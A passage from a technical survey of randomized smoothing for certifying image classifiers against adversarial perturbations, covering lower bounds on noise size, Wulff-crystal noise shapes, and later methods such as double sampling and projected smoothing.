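All of these limits take σ and p_A as given, so they don't rule out a larger certified radius with a different kind of noise. If networks could classify images much more accurately under that noise than under Gaussian noise of the same σ, then σ could be larger at the same p_A, and the radius would grow with it. Theorem 1 alone would permit an L∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet at p_A = 0.99 with σ = 1.7, whereas Gaussian noise needs σ = 5.2.

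Kumar and colleagues compared noise of different shapes on CIFAR-10 and found that p_A depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape. If that holds in general, changing the shape cannot raise p_A enough to offset a smaller radius from the formula.

Noise distributions with different shapes but the same variance can lead to different accuracy, depending on the network. Yang and colleagues compared Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise at equal variance on CIFAR-10. All three led to the same accuracy with a fully connected network. Uniform noise gave much higher accuracy with AlexNet, and its advantage was larger still with the more modern Wide ResNet. They attribute most of their improvement in L1 certificates to this advantage rather than to the formula for the radius.

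To find the source of the effect, they applied a fixed rotation in the space of pixel values, which mixes all the values together. When they rotated the noise and left the images alone, the advantage of uniform noise disappeared. When they rotated the images instead, it shrank but did not disappear. They attribute the advantage to convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels and happen to work well with this kind of noise on natural images. They also tried training a network on one kind of noise and smoothing with another, but accuracy was always best when the two matched.

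So the shape of the noise can raise p_A, but it would have to raise it a great deal to match the Gaussian's L∞ radius. Laplace noise would need a p_A of 0.9995 to match the radius that Gaussian noise certifies at 0.99. Uniform noise could not match it even with a p_A of 1, which would give a radius only 3% larger than 0.99 does. In Yang and colleagues' L∞ tests on CIFAR-10, noise with the same density in every direction, such as Gaussian noise, did better than noise shaped like a cube or an L1 ball.

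## The limit for every noise distribution

The pixel-sum argument of Kumar and colleagues requires the noise on different pixel values to be independent, or at least uncorrelated. Suppose each noisy copy also gets one random brightness shift, the same for all 150,528 values, with a standard deviation of 0.25, which makes the noise correlated. The standard deviation of the average value across copies then rises from 0.16 to 64 levels out of 255, so a classifier that uses the average can no longer detect an attacker who brightens every value by one level.

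Shifting the brightness of the whole image at random does not hide an attack that brightens half of the values and darkens the other half. A classifier can subtract one half's average from the other's, which cancels the random shift but not the attack. The cube of allowed perturbations has 2^150,528 corners, and noise that hides one may not hide another. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that noise from any distribution, correlated or not, must be large to hide them all.

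### What robustness requires of the noise

Blum and colleagues describe the vote by the gap Δ = p_A − p_B, which is 0.98 in the running example if a single runner-up gets the remaining 1%. They ask what noise has to look like if it protects every input with a gap above Δ against every perturbation of size r, whatever the base classifier. (Their paper writes δ for the gap and ε for the radius, but this report already uses those letters for the perturbation and the noise.)

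The condition in their Lemma 1.1 is that the total variation distance between the noise distribution and its copy shifted by any allowed perturbation is at most Δ.

To prove it, suppose the distance is larger than Δ for some allowed δ. Let X and Y again be noisy copies of x and x + δ. There is then a set S with P(X ∈ S) − P(Y ∈ S) > Δ. Write q for P(Y ∈ S), and take a two-class base classifier that answers partly at random. It returns A with probability 1 − q/2 on points inside S and ½ − q/2 on points outside. On any cloud of noisy copies, its total probability for A is

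½ + ½(share of the cloud in S − q).

On the new cloud the share is q, so A gets exactly half the vote and loses if ties go to the other class. On the old cloud A gets more than ½ + Δ/2, so the gap was above Δ. The noise should therefore have protected this input, but the prediction changed.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A is guaranteed to stay ahead only if the distance is below Δ/2, because A can lose Δ/2 of the vote while B gains the same amount.

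### Why hiding a shift takes large noise

The next step involves a single random number η and a shift t. Blum and colleagues give two lower bounds on the average size of η when η and η + t are within a total variation distance of Δ, one for large Δ and one for small Δ.

For large Δ they use Chebyshev's inequality. If η is nearly always within t/2 of zero, then η + t is nearly always within t/2 of t, and these two intervals do not overlap, so anyone could tell the two distributions apart. Putting in the probabilities gives

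E[η²] ≥ t²(1 − Δ)/8.

The bound for small Δ uses the fact that no interval of length t can hold more than a share Δ of the noise. Suppose the line is divided into consecutive intervals of length t. Shifting the noise by t moves the contents of each interval into the next one. If one interval held over Δ more of the noise than another, the increases between neighboring intervals from the emptier to the fuller would add up to more than the total variation distance allows. Intervals far enough out hold almost nothing, so no interval can hold more than Δ.

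Covering the stretch from −τ to τ takes at most 2τ/t + 1 such intervals. The noise therefore lands in that stretch with probability at most (2τ/t + 1)Δ, and otherwise its size is more than τ. Choosing the best τ gives E|η| ≥ t(1 − Δ)²/8Δ. Blum and colleagues then merge the two bounds into one that holds for every Δ:

E[η²] ≥ t²(1 − Δ)/200Δ².

### Many long directions at right angles

The result for one number also applies to an image with d values, along the direction of any perturbation δ. Ignoring the noise components in other directions cannot make the original and shifted noise distributions easier to tell apart, so the component along δ must satisfy the inequality with t equal to the L2 length of δ.

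That length is r√d at a corner of the L∞ cube. One corner forces the noise to be large in one direction only, which the brightness shift shows is cheap. Blum and colleagues therefore look for many corners at right angles to one another. They start from the single number 1 and repeatedly replace each vector v with the two vectors (v, v) and (v, −v), which are orthogonal. Two steps give

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1).

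After n steps there are 2ⁿ orthogonal vectors, each with 2ⁿ entries that are all 1 or −1. If d is not a power of two, the construction uses the largest power of two below d, called b, and pads the vectors with zeros to length d. The value of b is always more than d/2, and for ImageNet it is 131,072.

Scaled by r, each vector has an L∞ norm of r and an L2 length of r√b. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the noise is at least the sum of its squared components along these b directions. Each component contributes at least r²b(1 − Δ)/200Δ² on average, so the total is at least r²b²(1 − Δ)/200Δ². Since b is more than d/2, dividing by d gives a bound on the mean variance per pixel value (for noise with mean zero):

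σ² ≥ r²d(1 − Δ)/800Δ².

For another Lp norm with p of at least 2, the corner vectors have an L2 length of r·b^(1/2 − 1/p), and the same steps give

σ² ≥ r²d^(1 − 2/p)(1 − Δ)/800Δ².

The factor d^(1 − 2/p) equals 1 at p = 2, so the limit does not depend on the dimension there. For p above 2 the factor grows with d, and for an ImageNet image it is 53 for L3, 388 for L4 and 150,528 for L∞. Blum and colleagues say that an Lp radius of r is almost as hard to certify as an L2 radius of r·d^(1/2 − 1/p). Gaussian noise certifies exactly that L2 radius if σ grows in proportion to it, so no other noise can improve on the Gaussian's rate in d.

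### How much noise the theorem demands

For an L∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, r√d is 12.2. With a gap of 0.5, the theorem requires the square root of the mean variance to be at least about 0.61, while Gaussian noise needs a σ of 18. With a gap of 0.9, the theorem requires at least 0.15, and Gaussian noise needs 7.4.

So the theorem's demand is 30 times below the Gaussian's at the smaller gap, and almost 50 times below at the larger one. Blum and colleagues mention in a footnote that they did not try to optimise the constants. For a gap of 0.5, the factor of 30 breaks down like this:

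- Lemma 1.1 costs a factor of 2, because Gaussian noise would pass its test with a σ of 9.
- Using only half of the possible directions costs another 2.
- Merging the two one-dimensional bounds costs 2.5, since the Chebyshev bound alone is that much better at this gap.
- The remaining factor of 3 is the difference between Chebyshev's inequality and the actual Gaussian.

The pixel-sum argument gives much better constants if the attacker can choose the corner. Each pattern of signs, one per pixel value, gives a signed sum ±η₁ ± … ± η_d of the noise. The square of this sum, averaged over all 2^d patterns, is exactly η₁² + … + η_d², because every cross term ηᵢηⱼ appears as often with a plus as with a minus. At least one pattern therefore has a signed sum with variance at most dσ². The proof by Kumar and colleagues uses independence only to get this bound, so the rest of it holds for any noise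 that is symmetric about zero when the attacker uses the corner with that sign pattern and the base classifier uses the corresponding signed sum.

The table gives the σ that each argument requires for 8/255 on ImageNet with two classes.

| Gap Δ | p_A | Blum and colleagues | Pixel sum, best corner | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 8.6 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
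| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

### Reading "impossible"

A requirement of 0.61 does not make 8/255 impossible on ImageNet. The 2019 networks still classified 57% of images correctly at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. Blum and colleagues put the matter carefully in their title, which says that smoothing "might be unable" to certify L∞ robustness, and in their abstract, which says that the noise will "eventually" dominate the image. Their theorem establishes a rate. On its own it would not demand a σ of 5 until an image had about 10 million values, which is a photograph of roughly 1,840 × 1,840 pixels. (At the 3,072 values of CIFAR-10 there is room for useful certificates, such as their own at 2/255.)

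The pixel-sum column gives a better idea of the practical limit. If class A gets three quarters of the vote, symmetric noise needs a σ of at least 8.6 to certify an L∞ radius of 8/255, but pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

Both limits weaken as the vote approaches unanimity. At p_A = 0.9999, the pixel-sum limit is only 0.17, whereas a Gaussian needs 3.3. The inequalities are weak here because they must also hold for noise that leaves nearly all copies untouched, even though such noise certifies nothing. So neither theorem rules out a large radius when the vote is nearly unanimous, or gives any reason to expect one.

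### Noise on individual pixels

The bound on total noise would still allow most of the noise to fall on a few pixel values, leaving the rest of the picture clean. Blum and colleagues rule this out with a peeling argument. They first remove the value with the most noise. The noise must still protect against attacks that leave that value unchanged, so the remaining d − 1 values satisfy the same condition and the theorem applies to them. They then remove the next noisiest value and repeat the argument.

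The bound shrinks as the number of values left falls, but it stays useful until few remain. At a gap of 0.5 and a radius of 8/255, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 0.43 on at least half of the ImageNet values, and at least 0.06 on 99% of them. Their Theorem 1.3 gives the general result that, for p above 2, the noise variance on at least 99% of the values grows in proportion to r²d^(1 − 2/p)(1 − Δ)/Δ².

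The second half of Theorem 1.3 concerns independent noise with the same distribution on every value. For some s above cr(1 − Δ)/Δ, where c is a fixed constant, the noise ζ on one value must satisfy

P(|ζ| > s) ≥ (cr(1 − Δ)/sΔ)^(2p/(p − 2)).

For L∞ the exponent is 2, so the right side falls only as 1/s². Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian or Laplace distribution.

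The inequality has to hold at only one s, so it does not by itself require heavy tails. Gaussian noise satisfies it if σ grows with √d, and its tails are still light. A single distribution used for images of every size would need heavy tails, because the required variance grows in proportion to d and no finite value is enough for every d. But even heavy tails are not sufficient when the noise is drawn independently for each value. Any shift makes the noise on one value at least slightly distinguishable from its shifted copy, and the overlap between the original and shifted noise on the whole image shrinks exponentially in d. No fixed distribution, heavy-tailed or not, can therefore certify the same L∞ radius in all dimensions.

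### The best shape for each norm

Blum and colleagues limit the size of the noise but not its shape. Yang and colleagues work out which shape suits each norm, starting with noise spread uniformly over a region of fixed volume.

When an attacker moves the cloud slightly, a thin layer of it leaves the region it occupied. The worst base classifier assigns exactly this layer to another class. The layer's volume is the length of the move times the area of the shadow that the region casts in that direction. The best region is therefore the one that makes the largest such product, over all the moves the attacker can choose, as small as possible.

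In two dimensions, an attacker with an L1 limit of t can move farthest along the axes. A square of area 1 with its sides along the axes has a width of 1 perpendicular to such a move, so it loses an area of t. The same square turned by 45 degrees has the shape of the L1 ball. Its width is √2, so it loses 1.41t. Under an L∞ limit of t, the longest moves are diagonal, with a length of 1.41t. The upright square then loses 2t and the turned one loses 1.41t. Under both limits, the square with the same shape as the set of attacks loses more area.

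The general answer is the Wulff crystal, a shape from physics. In 1901 George Wulff proposed that a crystal settles into the form with the least surface energy for its volume. Yang and colleagues build the Wulff crystal for a norm from the corners of its unit ball. Each corner gives a line segment through the centre, and the crystal is the set of all sums of one point from each segment. The corners of the L1 ball lie on the axes, so its crystal is a cube. For L2 the crystal is a ball. For L∞ it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron, a twelve-sided solid, in three. In higher dimensions it has no simpler description than this construction from the 2^d corners.

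The optimality theorem in "Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes" also covers non-uniform noise. It compares symmetric, reasonably smooth densities whose level sets (the sets of points with a given density) enclose the same volumes. Among these, the density with level sets shaped like the Wulff crystal is the most robust, but only at inputs where p_A is barely above one half. The theorem does not cover confident predictions, and fixing the volumes controls the variance only indirectly.

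The crystal for L∞ is too complicated to sample from. Yang and colleagues proved that a sphere, unlike a cube or an L1 ball, approximates it to within a constant ratio and approaches the optimum as d grows. The best noise against L∞ attacks therefore has nearly spherical level sets, and the level sets of Gaussian noise are already spherical.

### What the cube gained for L1

The theory implies that noise with cubical level sets is the preferred choice against L1 attacks, and uniform noise in a cube is the simplest kind. How uniform noise compares with other noise depends strongly on p_A. The table gives the certified L1 radius at σ = 0.25.

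| p_A | Uniform in a cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Uniform noise is best up to a p_A of about 0.93 and worst when the vote is nearly unanimous, which fits a theorem about inputs with p_A near one half. In practice, a larger σ makes up for this. Yang and colleagues trained networks at a range of noise levels, and the next table gives the best certified accuracy they reported at each radius, in per cent, with 100,000 votes per image. The Laplace rows use the exact radius that Teng and colleagues derived in 2019.

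| Images and noise | L1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 28 |

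Li and colleagues' stability training penalises the network when its output on a noisy image differs from its output on the clean one. Pretraining on shrunken ImageNet images raised the CIFAR-10 figure at a radius of 4.0 further, to 33%, eleven times the Laplace result. The Laplace rows do not include stability training, so the fair way to compare the noise distributions is to use the first two rows of each group.

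Yang and colleagues also tried exponential and power-law noise with cubical level sets. With well-chosen parameters, these matched uniform noise but did not beat it, although their tails are quite different. Noise with other level sets did worse. The shape of the level sets therefore seems to matter more than the tails. Similarly, in their L2 experiments, several kinds of noise with spherical level sets matched the Gaussian, but none beat it.

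### A limit that includes accuracy

Yang and colleagues regard the theorem of Blum and colleagues as indirect evidence, because it shows that the noise must be large without showing that large noise makes a classifier useless. The brightness shift illustrates the difference. It can have an enormous variance on every pixel value, and a classifier can undo it by subtracting the average. (The orthogonal corners do force the noise to spread over at least half as many directions as there are values, so a single trick like this would not suffice.)

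Their own theorem puts accuracy into the assumptions. It also allows the noise distribution to change from one input to the next in any way at all, which neither of the other 2020 results does. They call a smoothing scheme useful, with parameters r, s and ℓ, if it meets two conditions:

1. Robustness: if two inputs are less than r apart and a base classifier gives a class at least ½ + s of the noisy copies of one, it gives that class at least ½ of the noisy copies of the other.
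2. Accuracy: if two inputs are at least 1 apart, there is some base classifier whose probability for a class differs between them by at least ℓ.

Theorem 7.3 states that there are universal constants c and K such that every useful scheme with s/ℓ < c has

r ≤ K(s/ℓ)^(1/4)/C₂.

C₂ is the cotype-2 constant of the norm, a quantity from the geometry of Banach spaces. It is the smallest C for which every list of vectors x₁, …, x_n satisfies

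average of ‖±x₁ ± … ± x_n‖ ≥ (1/C)·√(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²),

where the average runs over all choices of signs. For Lp norms with p above 2, C₂ is at least a constant times d^(1/2 − 1/p), so r shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For p up to 2 the theorem gives a constant, which means that certified L1 and L2 radii cannot grow with the dimension either. Gaussian noise achieves these rates for every p.

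Suppose each of the d vectors xⱼ changes a different pixel value from black to white. Any signed sum of these changes has L∞ norm 1, since no value changes by more than 1. The right side without the factor 1/C is √d, so C₂ is at least √d for L∞.

Smoothing maps each image to a cloud of noisy copies. The total variation distance between two clouds is half the L1 distance between their densities, so the clouds lie in an L1 space, where random signed sums have to grow roughly like the square root of the number of terms. The accuracy condition keeps the clouds of distant images at least ℓ apart, and the robustness condition keeps the clouds of nearby images within 2s of each other. A map that did both well at a large r would fit the L∞ geometry into an L1 space with little distortion. This is impossible because signed sums grow differently in the two geometries. The full proof uses earlier theorems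 about such embeddings and passes through a Hilbert space.

### How far the conditions reach

Yang and colleagues' theorem is narrower in two ways than their description of it as a barrier for every technique that uses only the probability of the correct class.

The proof requires s/ℓ to be at most 1/162. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, s is at most 0.0062, so the theorem covers only schemes that certify the radius r even where p_A is only about 0.506. At such inputs, Gaussian noise certifies an L2 radius of just 0.016σ. The running example has s = 0.49, which is far too large for this theorem. The theorem of Blum and colleagues does apply to the example, but its constants are loose and it covers only noise that has the same distribution at every input.

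The accuracy condition is also stronger than it looks. Yang and colleagues call it very mild because it requires only that some classifier can tell two distant images apart, but two images at an L∞ distance of 1 may differ only in a single value that goes from black to white. A scheme whose noise hides that difference fails the condition, even if every bird and car remains recognisable. With Gaussian noise at σ = 5.2, the level that certifies 8/255 on ImageNet at p_A = 0.99, ℓ is only 0.08.

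Smoothing can keep the same certified L∞ radius and accuracy as pictures are enlarged, provided the noise grows with them. This does not contradict the theorem, because the noise eventually hides single pixels and the scheme no longer meets the definition of useful. The limit therefore applies to tasks that depend on fine detail, such as telling two species apart by their beaks, but it can be avoided where the evidence for a class covers a fixed share of the image.

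(The theorem also assumes two classes. Yang and colleagues note that it carries over to current methods with more classes, since those methods only bound the top two classes separately.)

### Do L2 radii shrink too?

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extended the bad news to L2, the norm for which Gaussian smoothing works best. Their bound covers every continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state it as

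R < (5/√d)·Ψ⁻¹(p_A/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the radius of the ball around the origin that contains a share p of the noise.

Wu and colleagues obtain the bound from a base classifier f that returns class A only on the part of a ball to one side of a flat cut. The reasoning can go as follows. Suppose the ball around x has radius ρ and contains slightly more than a share p_A of the noisy copies. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball lies close to any plane through its centre. A cut at a distance of 5ρ/√d from the centre removes less than one part in two million of the noise in the ball, at least in a suitably chosen direction. Let f return A on what remains. If the attacker moves the image by 5ρ/√d perpendicular to the cut and towards it, the centre of the noisy copies lands on the cut. The noise is symmetric, so at least half of the copies are then beyond the cut, where f does not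 return A, and A loses its majority.

The factor 5/√d seems to imply that L2 radii must vanish for large images. Wu and colleagues summarise their result on a poster as a radius of O(1/√d). Xia and colleagues cite the same decline as their reason for splitting an image in two and smoothing the halves separately.

But Ψ⁻¹ also depends on d. Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, so the ball must have about that radius, and the two factors of √d cancel. At p_A = 0.99, the bound is 5.15σ for a CIFAR-10 image and 5.02σ for an ImageNet image, which has 49 times as many dimensions. With σ = 0.25, these bounds are 1.29 and 1.26. The bound approaches 5σ from above as the dimension grows. No correct upper bound can be smaller than 2.33σ at this p_A, because Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues certifies that radius in every dimension.

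The graphs that show a decline hold the total noise fixed instead. Both papers plot the bound for σ = 1/√d and a probability of 0.999. The noise vector then has a length of about 1 whatever the size of the image, and on ImageNet each value gets a σ of 0.0026, or about two thirds of one level on the 0–255 scale. The bound falls to 0.013 because each value gets so little noise. The exact Gaussian radius, 3.09σ, falls in the same proportion, to 0.008.

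The results from 2019 suggest that a network can tolerate a greater length of noise when the noise is spread over more values, which weakens the case for fixing the total. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a length of about 14 on CIFAR-10 and 97 on ImageNet. The smoothed classifiers were right on 77% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of ImageNet images, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Wu and colleagues themselves say that training with noise can relieve some of the limitations in practice.

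They also derive a second bound, which replaces Ψ⁻¹ with a radius computed for each image, and test it on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They report that the gap between the certified radius and their upper bounds is small on real data. For Gaussian noise, the certified radius is already the largest a probability-only certificate can give, so the gap measures only the slack in the upper bounds.

For p above 2, Wu and colleagues extend the first bound to noise that is the same in every direction, replacing 5/√d with 5/d^(1 − 1/p). For L∞ the bound is 5/d times a length of about σ√d, or roughly 5σ/√d, so it shrinks as the dimension grows. In the running example the bound is 0.82/255, about twice the 0.38/255 certified with Gaussian noise.

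## Attempts to get past the limits

The 2020 theorems apply to certificates computed from the class probabilities under one noise distribution. The worst-case classifier in their proofs may use every pixel value, and the perturbed input may be any list of d numbers, even one that is not a valid image. Most of the proofs also assume the same noise distribution at every input. Researchers have since tried to remove each of these assumptions.

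Some methods keep the same smoothed classifier and only compute a better certificate for it. The certified radius can't exceed the classifier's true robust radius, and for L2 there may not be much left to gain. The attack by Cohen and colleagues succeeded within twice the certified radius on 53% of images, so no valid certificate for their classifier could have twice the radius on those images. It is less clear how much L∞ certificates could improve, because the attack limited only the L2 norm of the perturbation.

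### The slope of the vote

The half-space in Theorem 1 makes the vote change as fast as possible when the input moves. In the running example, p_A initially falls by 0.107 per unit of L2 distance as the image moves straight towards the boundary. If the actual classifier's vote changes more slowly than that, the base classifier can't be this half-space, and a larger radius may be provable.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, both measure the gradient of p_A, the list of d numbers giving the rate at which p_A changes with each pixel value. Levine and colleagues certify the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and its gradient alone under Gaussian noise.

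For L2, the gradient adds little. Suppose the gradient of the vote is zero at the image. The worst base classifier then has two parallel boundaries, one on each side of the image, with 0.5% of the noisy copies beyond each. Since Φ⁻¹(0.995) ≈ 2.576, the boundaries are 0.64 away, and the certified radius rises from 0.58 to 0.64. Even the slab classifier described earlier, which no perturbation can fool, would have a certified radius of only 0.64. The gain is larger when the vote is close. At p_A = 0.6, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.06 to 0.17.

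The same two-boundary classifier can be oriented toward any corner of the L∞ cube, so a zero gradient at p_A = 0.99 raises the certified L∞ radius only from 0.38/255 to 0.42/255. A steep gradient could raise it much more. If the gradient is as steep as possible, the base classifier must be a half-space, and the gradient shows which pixel values it uses. For the earlier classifier that uses only a 10 × 10 pixel patch, this would raise the certified L∞ radius from 0.38/255 to 8.6/255.

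Trained networks don't seem to be close to that case. Levine and colleagues describe their improvements as modest and call this "a meaningful negative result", because their certificate is tight and using the gradient differently can't improve it.

The gradient is also hard to measure. It equals the average of ε/σ² over the noisy copies that f labels A, counting the others as zero, and the number of copies needed to estimate the full gradient grows in proportion to d. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 billion copies for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet, or about 35 years per ImageNet image at the speed of CERTIFY in 2019. They avoid this by estimating only norms of the gradient, such as the L1 and L2 norms needed for an L∞ certificate.

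Even so, Levine and colleagues' experiments used 200,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, where the improvement was small. They also propose a modified Gaussian smoothing, called dipole smoothing, with a related certificate that does not get harder to estimate as d grows.

### A second noise distribution

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure how often f returns class A under a second noise distribution, instead of measuring a gradient. The certificate then has to hold only for base classifiers that match the probabilities of class A under both distributions. They use the second distribution only for the certificate, so the smoothed classifier and its accuracy stay the same.

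In principle, one well-chosen extra distribution is enough to make the certificate equal the true robust radius. Suppose there are two classes, and the extra distribution covers exactly the region where f returns A. The probability of A under it is then 1, so f returns A throughout the region. The probability of A under the first distribution implies that f returns A almost nowhere else, so the two probabilities together determine f. But nobody knows this region for a neural network, so Li and colleagues use noise restricted to a ball around the image.

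Their main theorem gives a radius that grows with the dimension. It needs a condition that they call concentration: f returns the correct class on every Gaussian noise vector shorter than some length T, except on a set of probability zero. T is set so that a fixed share of the noise vectors, such as half, are shorter than T. If this holds and d is large enough, then the certified L2 radius is at least

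0.02σ√d.

Dividing the L2 radius by √d gives an L∞ radius of 0.02σ, regardless of the dimension d. At σ = 0.25 this is 1.3/255, compared with 0.38/255 in the running example.

The theorem also needs smoothing noise other than the standard Gaussian. Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length, about 97 for an ImageNet image at σ = 0.25, with a standard deviation of only 0.18. In high dimensions, a perturbation is almost perpendicular to most noise vectors, so after a perturbation of length 9.7, a typical noisy copy is √(97² + 9.7²) ≈ 97.5 from the original image, almost three standard deviations farther than before. If f returns A only within 97 of the original image, nearly all noisy copies of the perturbed image fall outside that region. Li and colleagues prove that with standard Gaussian noise, no certification method can reach a radius proportional to √d from concentration alone.

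They therefore multiply the Gaussian density by ‖ε‖^(−2k), with k just below d/2, and rescale the noise to keep its average squared length the same. In their ImageNet version, with k = d/2 − 4, the noise length has a standard deviation of about 24 instead of 0.18, and 57% of the noise vectors are shorter than 97. After a perturbation of 9.7, more than half of the noisy copies are still inside the ball, so class A keeps its majority.

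*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the √d result to another family of noise distributions, under a similar concentration condition. The paper also shows that a bound in one of its proofs grows at a rate equivalent to √d, although it appears to grow faster.

### Whether trained networks meet the condition

Li and colleagues tested the concentration condition on an ImageNet network that Salman and colleagues had trained for σ = 0.5. They took 100 test images, kept the 89 that the network classified correctly without noise, and tried 1,000 random perturbations at each of several lengths. For most images, the network was right almost every time up to some length and wrong almost every time beyond it. They concluded that a well-trained network may meet the condition for a significant portion of images.

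But the theorem requires f to be right with probability exactly 1, and a geometric argument rules this out for most images. Suppose two images of different classes both meet the condition, with T set to the median length of the noise vectors, which is about σ√d. If the images are less than 2σ√d apart, the balls around them overlap, and f would have to return both classes in the overlap. At σ = 0.5, 2σ√d is 388, the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. No two images can be further apart, so essentially only one class could meet the condition. At σ = 0.25, the images must be at least 194 apart, but even two images of uniformly random pixels are typically only 158 apart.

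The test did not detect this because the other class takes up a tiny share of such a ball, so random perturbations almost never land there. But even a tiny share matters. When Li and colleagues replaced the probability of 1 with the lower bound that a finite number of votes can establish, the radius's growth with √d quickly levelled off in their simulations. The radius was still larger than the ordinary one and rose with the number of votes.

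On the network trained by Salman and colleagues, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radii that the ordinary method gave under the modified noise. The gains were smaller on networks trained for the modified noise, which already had higher certified accuracy. The table shows the percentage certified accuracy on ImageNet, using a total of 100,000 votes per image. "Consistency" is a training method that penalises a network for changing its answer between noisy copies of an image.

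| Training and certificate | L2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, ordinary certificate | 47.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Noise only, double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |
| Consistency, ordinary certificate | 49.8 | 36.8 | 19.1 | 8.5 |
| Consistency, double sampling | 52.4 | 39.3 | 22.6 | 10.4 |

On CIFAR-10, double sampling raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 4.1% to 6.4% with noise-only training. It adds about 3 seconds per ImageNet image to the 200 seconds needed for the votes. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that standard Gaussian noise with strong training does as well or slightly better, even with the ordinary certificate. SmoothAdv had already reached 28% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet in 2019. Li and colleagues suspect that training designed for double sampling would do better, since all existing training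 methods were designed for the ordinary certificate.

### The best possible certificate and its cost

Ettedgui and colleagues extend the idea by querying f under many noise distributions. They use a generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma, in which the worst region is the set of points where the density of the shifted noise is at most a weighted sum of the query distributions' densities. Each extra distribution rules out some classifiers, so the certificate can only improve.

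They prove that with enough noise distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the perfect one, which uses complete knowledge of f. The proof, for smoothing with uniform noise in a cube, divides the space into small cells and queries f with uniform noise inside each cell. If f always returns A there, the whole cell belongs to A. Together, these cells form a region that lies inside the true region for A and fills it as the cells shrink.

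The number of distributions in this proof grows exponentially with d. For an ImageNet image, even two cells along each axis would require 2^150,528 distributions. Using that many is close to checking the network everywhere, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

Prior knowledge of f can greatly reduce the number. If the decision boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a given point, noise in two balls of different sizes is enough to find the cone's angle and compute the perfect certificate. Ettedgui and colleagues hope that something similar will work for ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, but they don't prove it.

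Ettedgui and colleagues also make part of the calculation easier. If the query distributions are Gaussian and the smoothing noise is the same in every direction, computing the probability of the worst region requires sampling in only two dimensions, one along the attack and one for the length of the perpendicular component. Finding the right weights is still a difficult optimisation problem, and the paper gives no certificates for trained networks. Ettedgui and colleagues say that the obstacles have moved "from an impossibility result to computational challenges". That is accurate, but in 150,528 dimensions, needing an exponential amount of computation is hardly less of an obstacle than an impossibility result.

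### Smoothing in a subspace

Another group of methods limits which parts of the image the classifier can use. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Pfrommer and colleagues project the image onto a lower-dimensional subspace before classifying it. The method builds on the hypothesis that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer than d dimensions.

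The projection discards the part of a perturbation that is perpendicular to the subspace. If P is the projection, the smoothed prediction is safe whenever

‖Pδ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified region therefore extends without limit in every direction that P discards, so it is no longer a ball and its volume can be far larger. This is why Xia and colleagues describe the gain as a better lower bound on the certified volume.

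The larger certified volume does not increase the L2 radius, because an attacker can choose a direction that the projection P keeps, and in those directions the certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Whether the L∞ radius improves depends on the subspace. If P keeps only m of the pixel values, an L∞ perturbation of size r has an L2 length of at most r√m after projection, instead of r√d. But if the subspace contains the direction that brightens every value equally, a uniform change of brightness keeps its full length of r√d, and the L∞ certificate is no better than before, even if the subspace has few dimensions.

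Projecting the image before adding noise also cannot raise p_A beyond what ordinary smoothing can achieve. The base classifier in ordinary smoothing can apply the same projection to each noisy copy, which gives the same distribution as projecting the image first and then adding noise within the subspace.

Awasthi and colleagues (2020) improved L∞ certificates by building a classifier on a projection of this kind, using patterns made of cosine waves. According to Li and colleagues, the classifier still fell short of the best certified accuracy because it is hard to find a low-dimensional subspace that keeps enough of the image for good classification. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, add that working in fewer dimensions can also reduce computation.

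### Two half-size images

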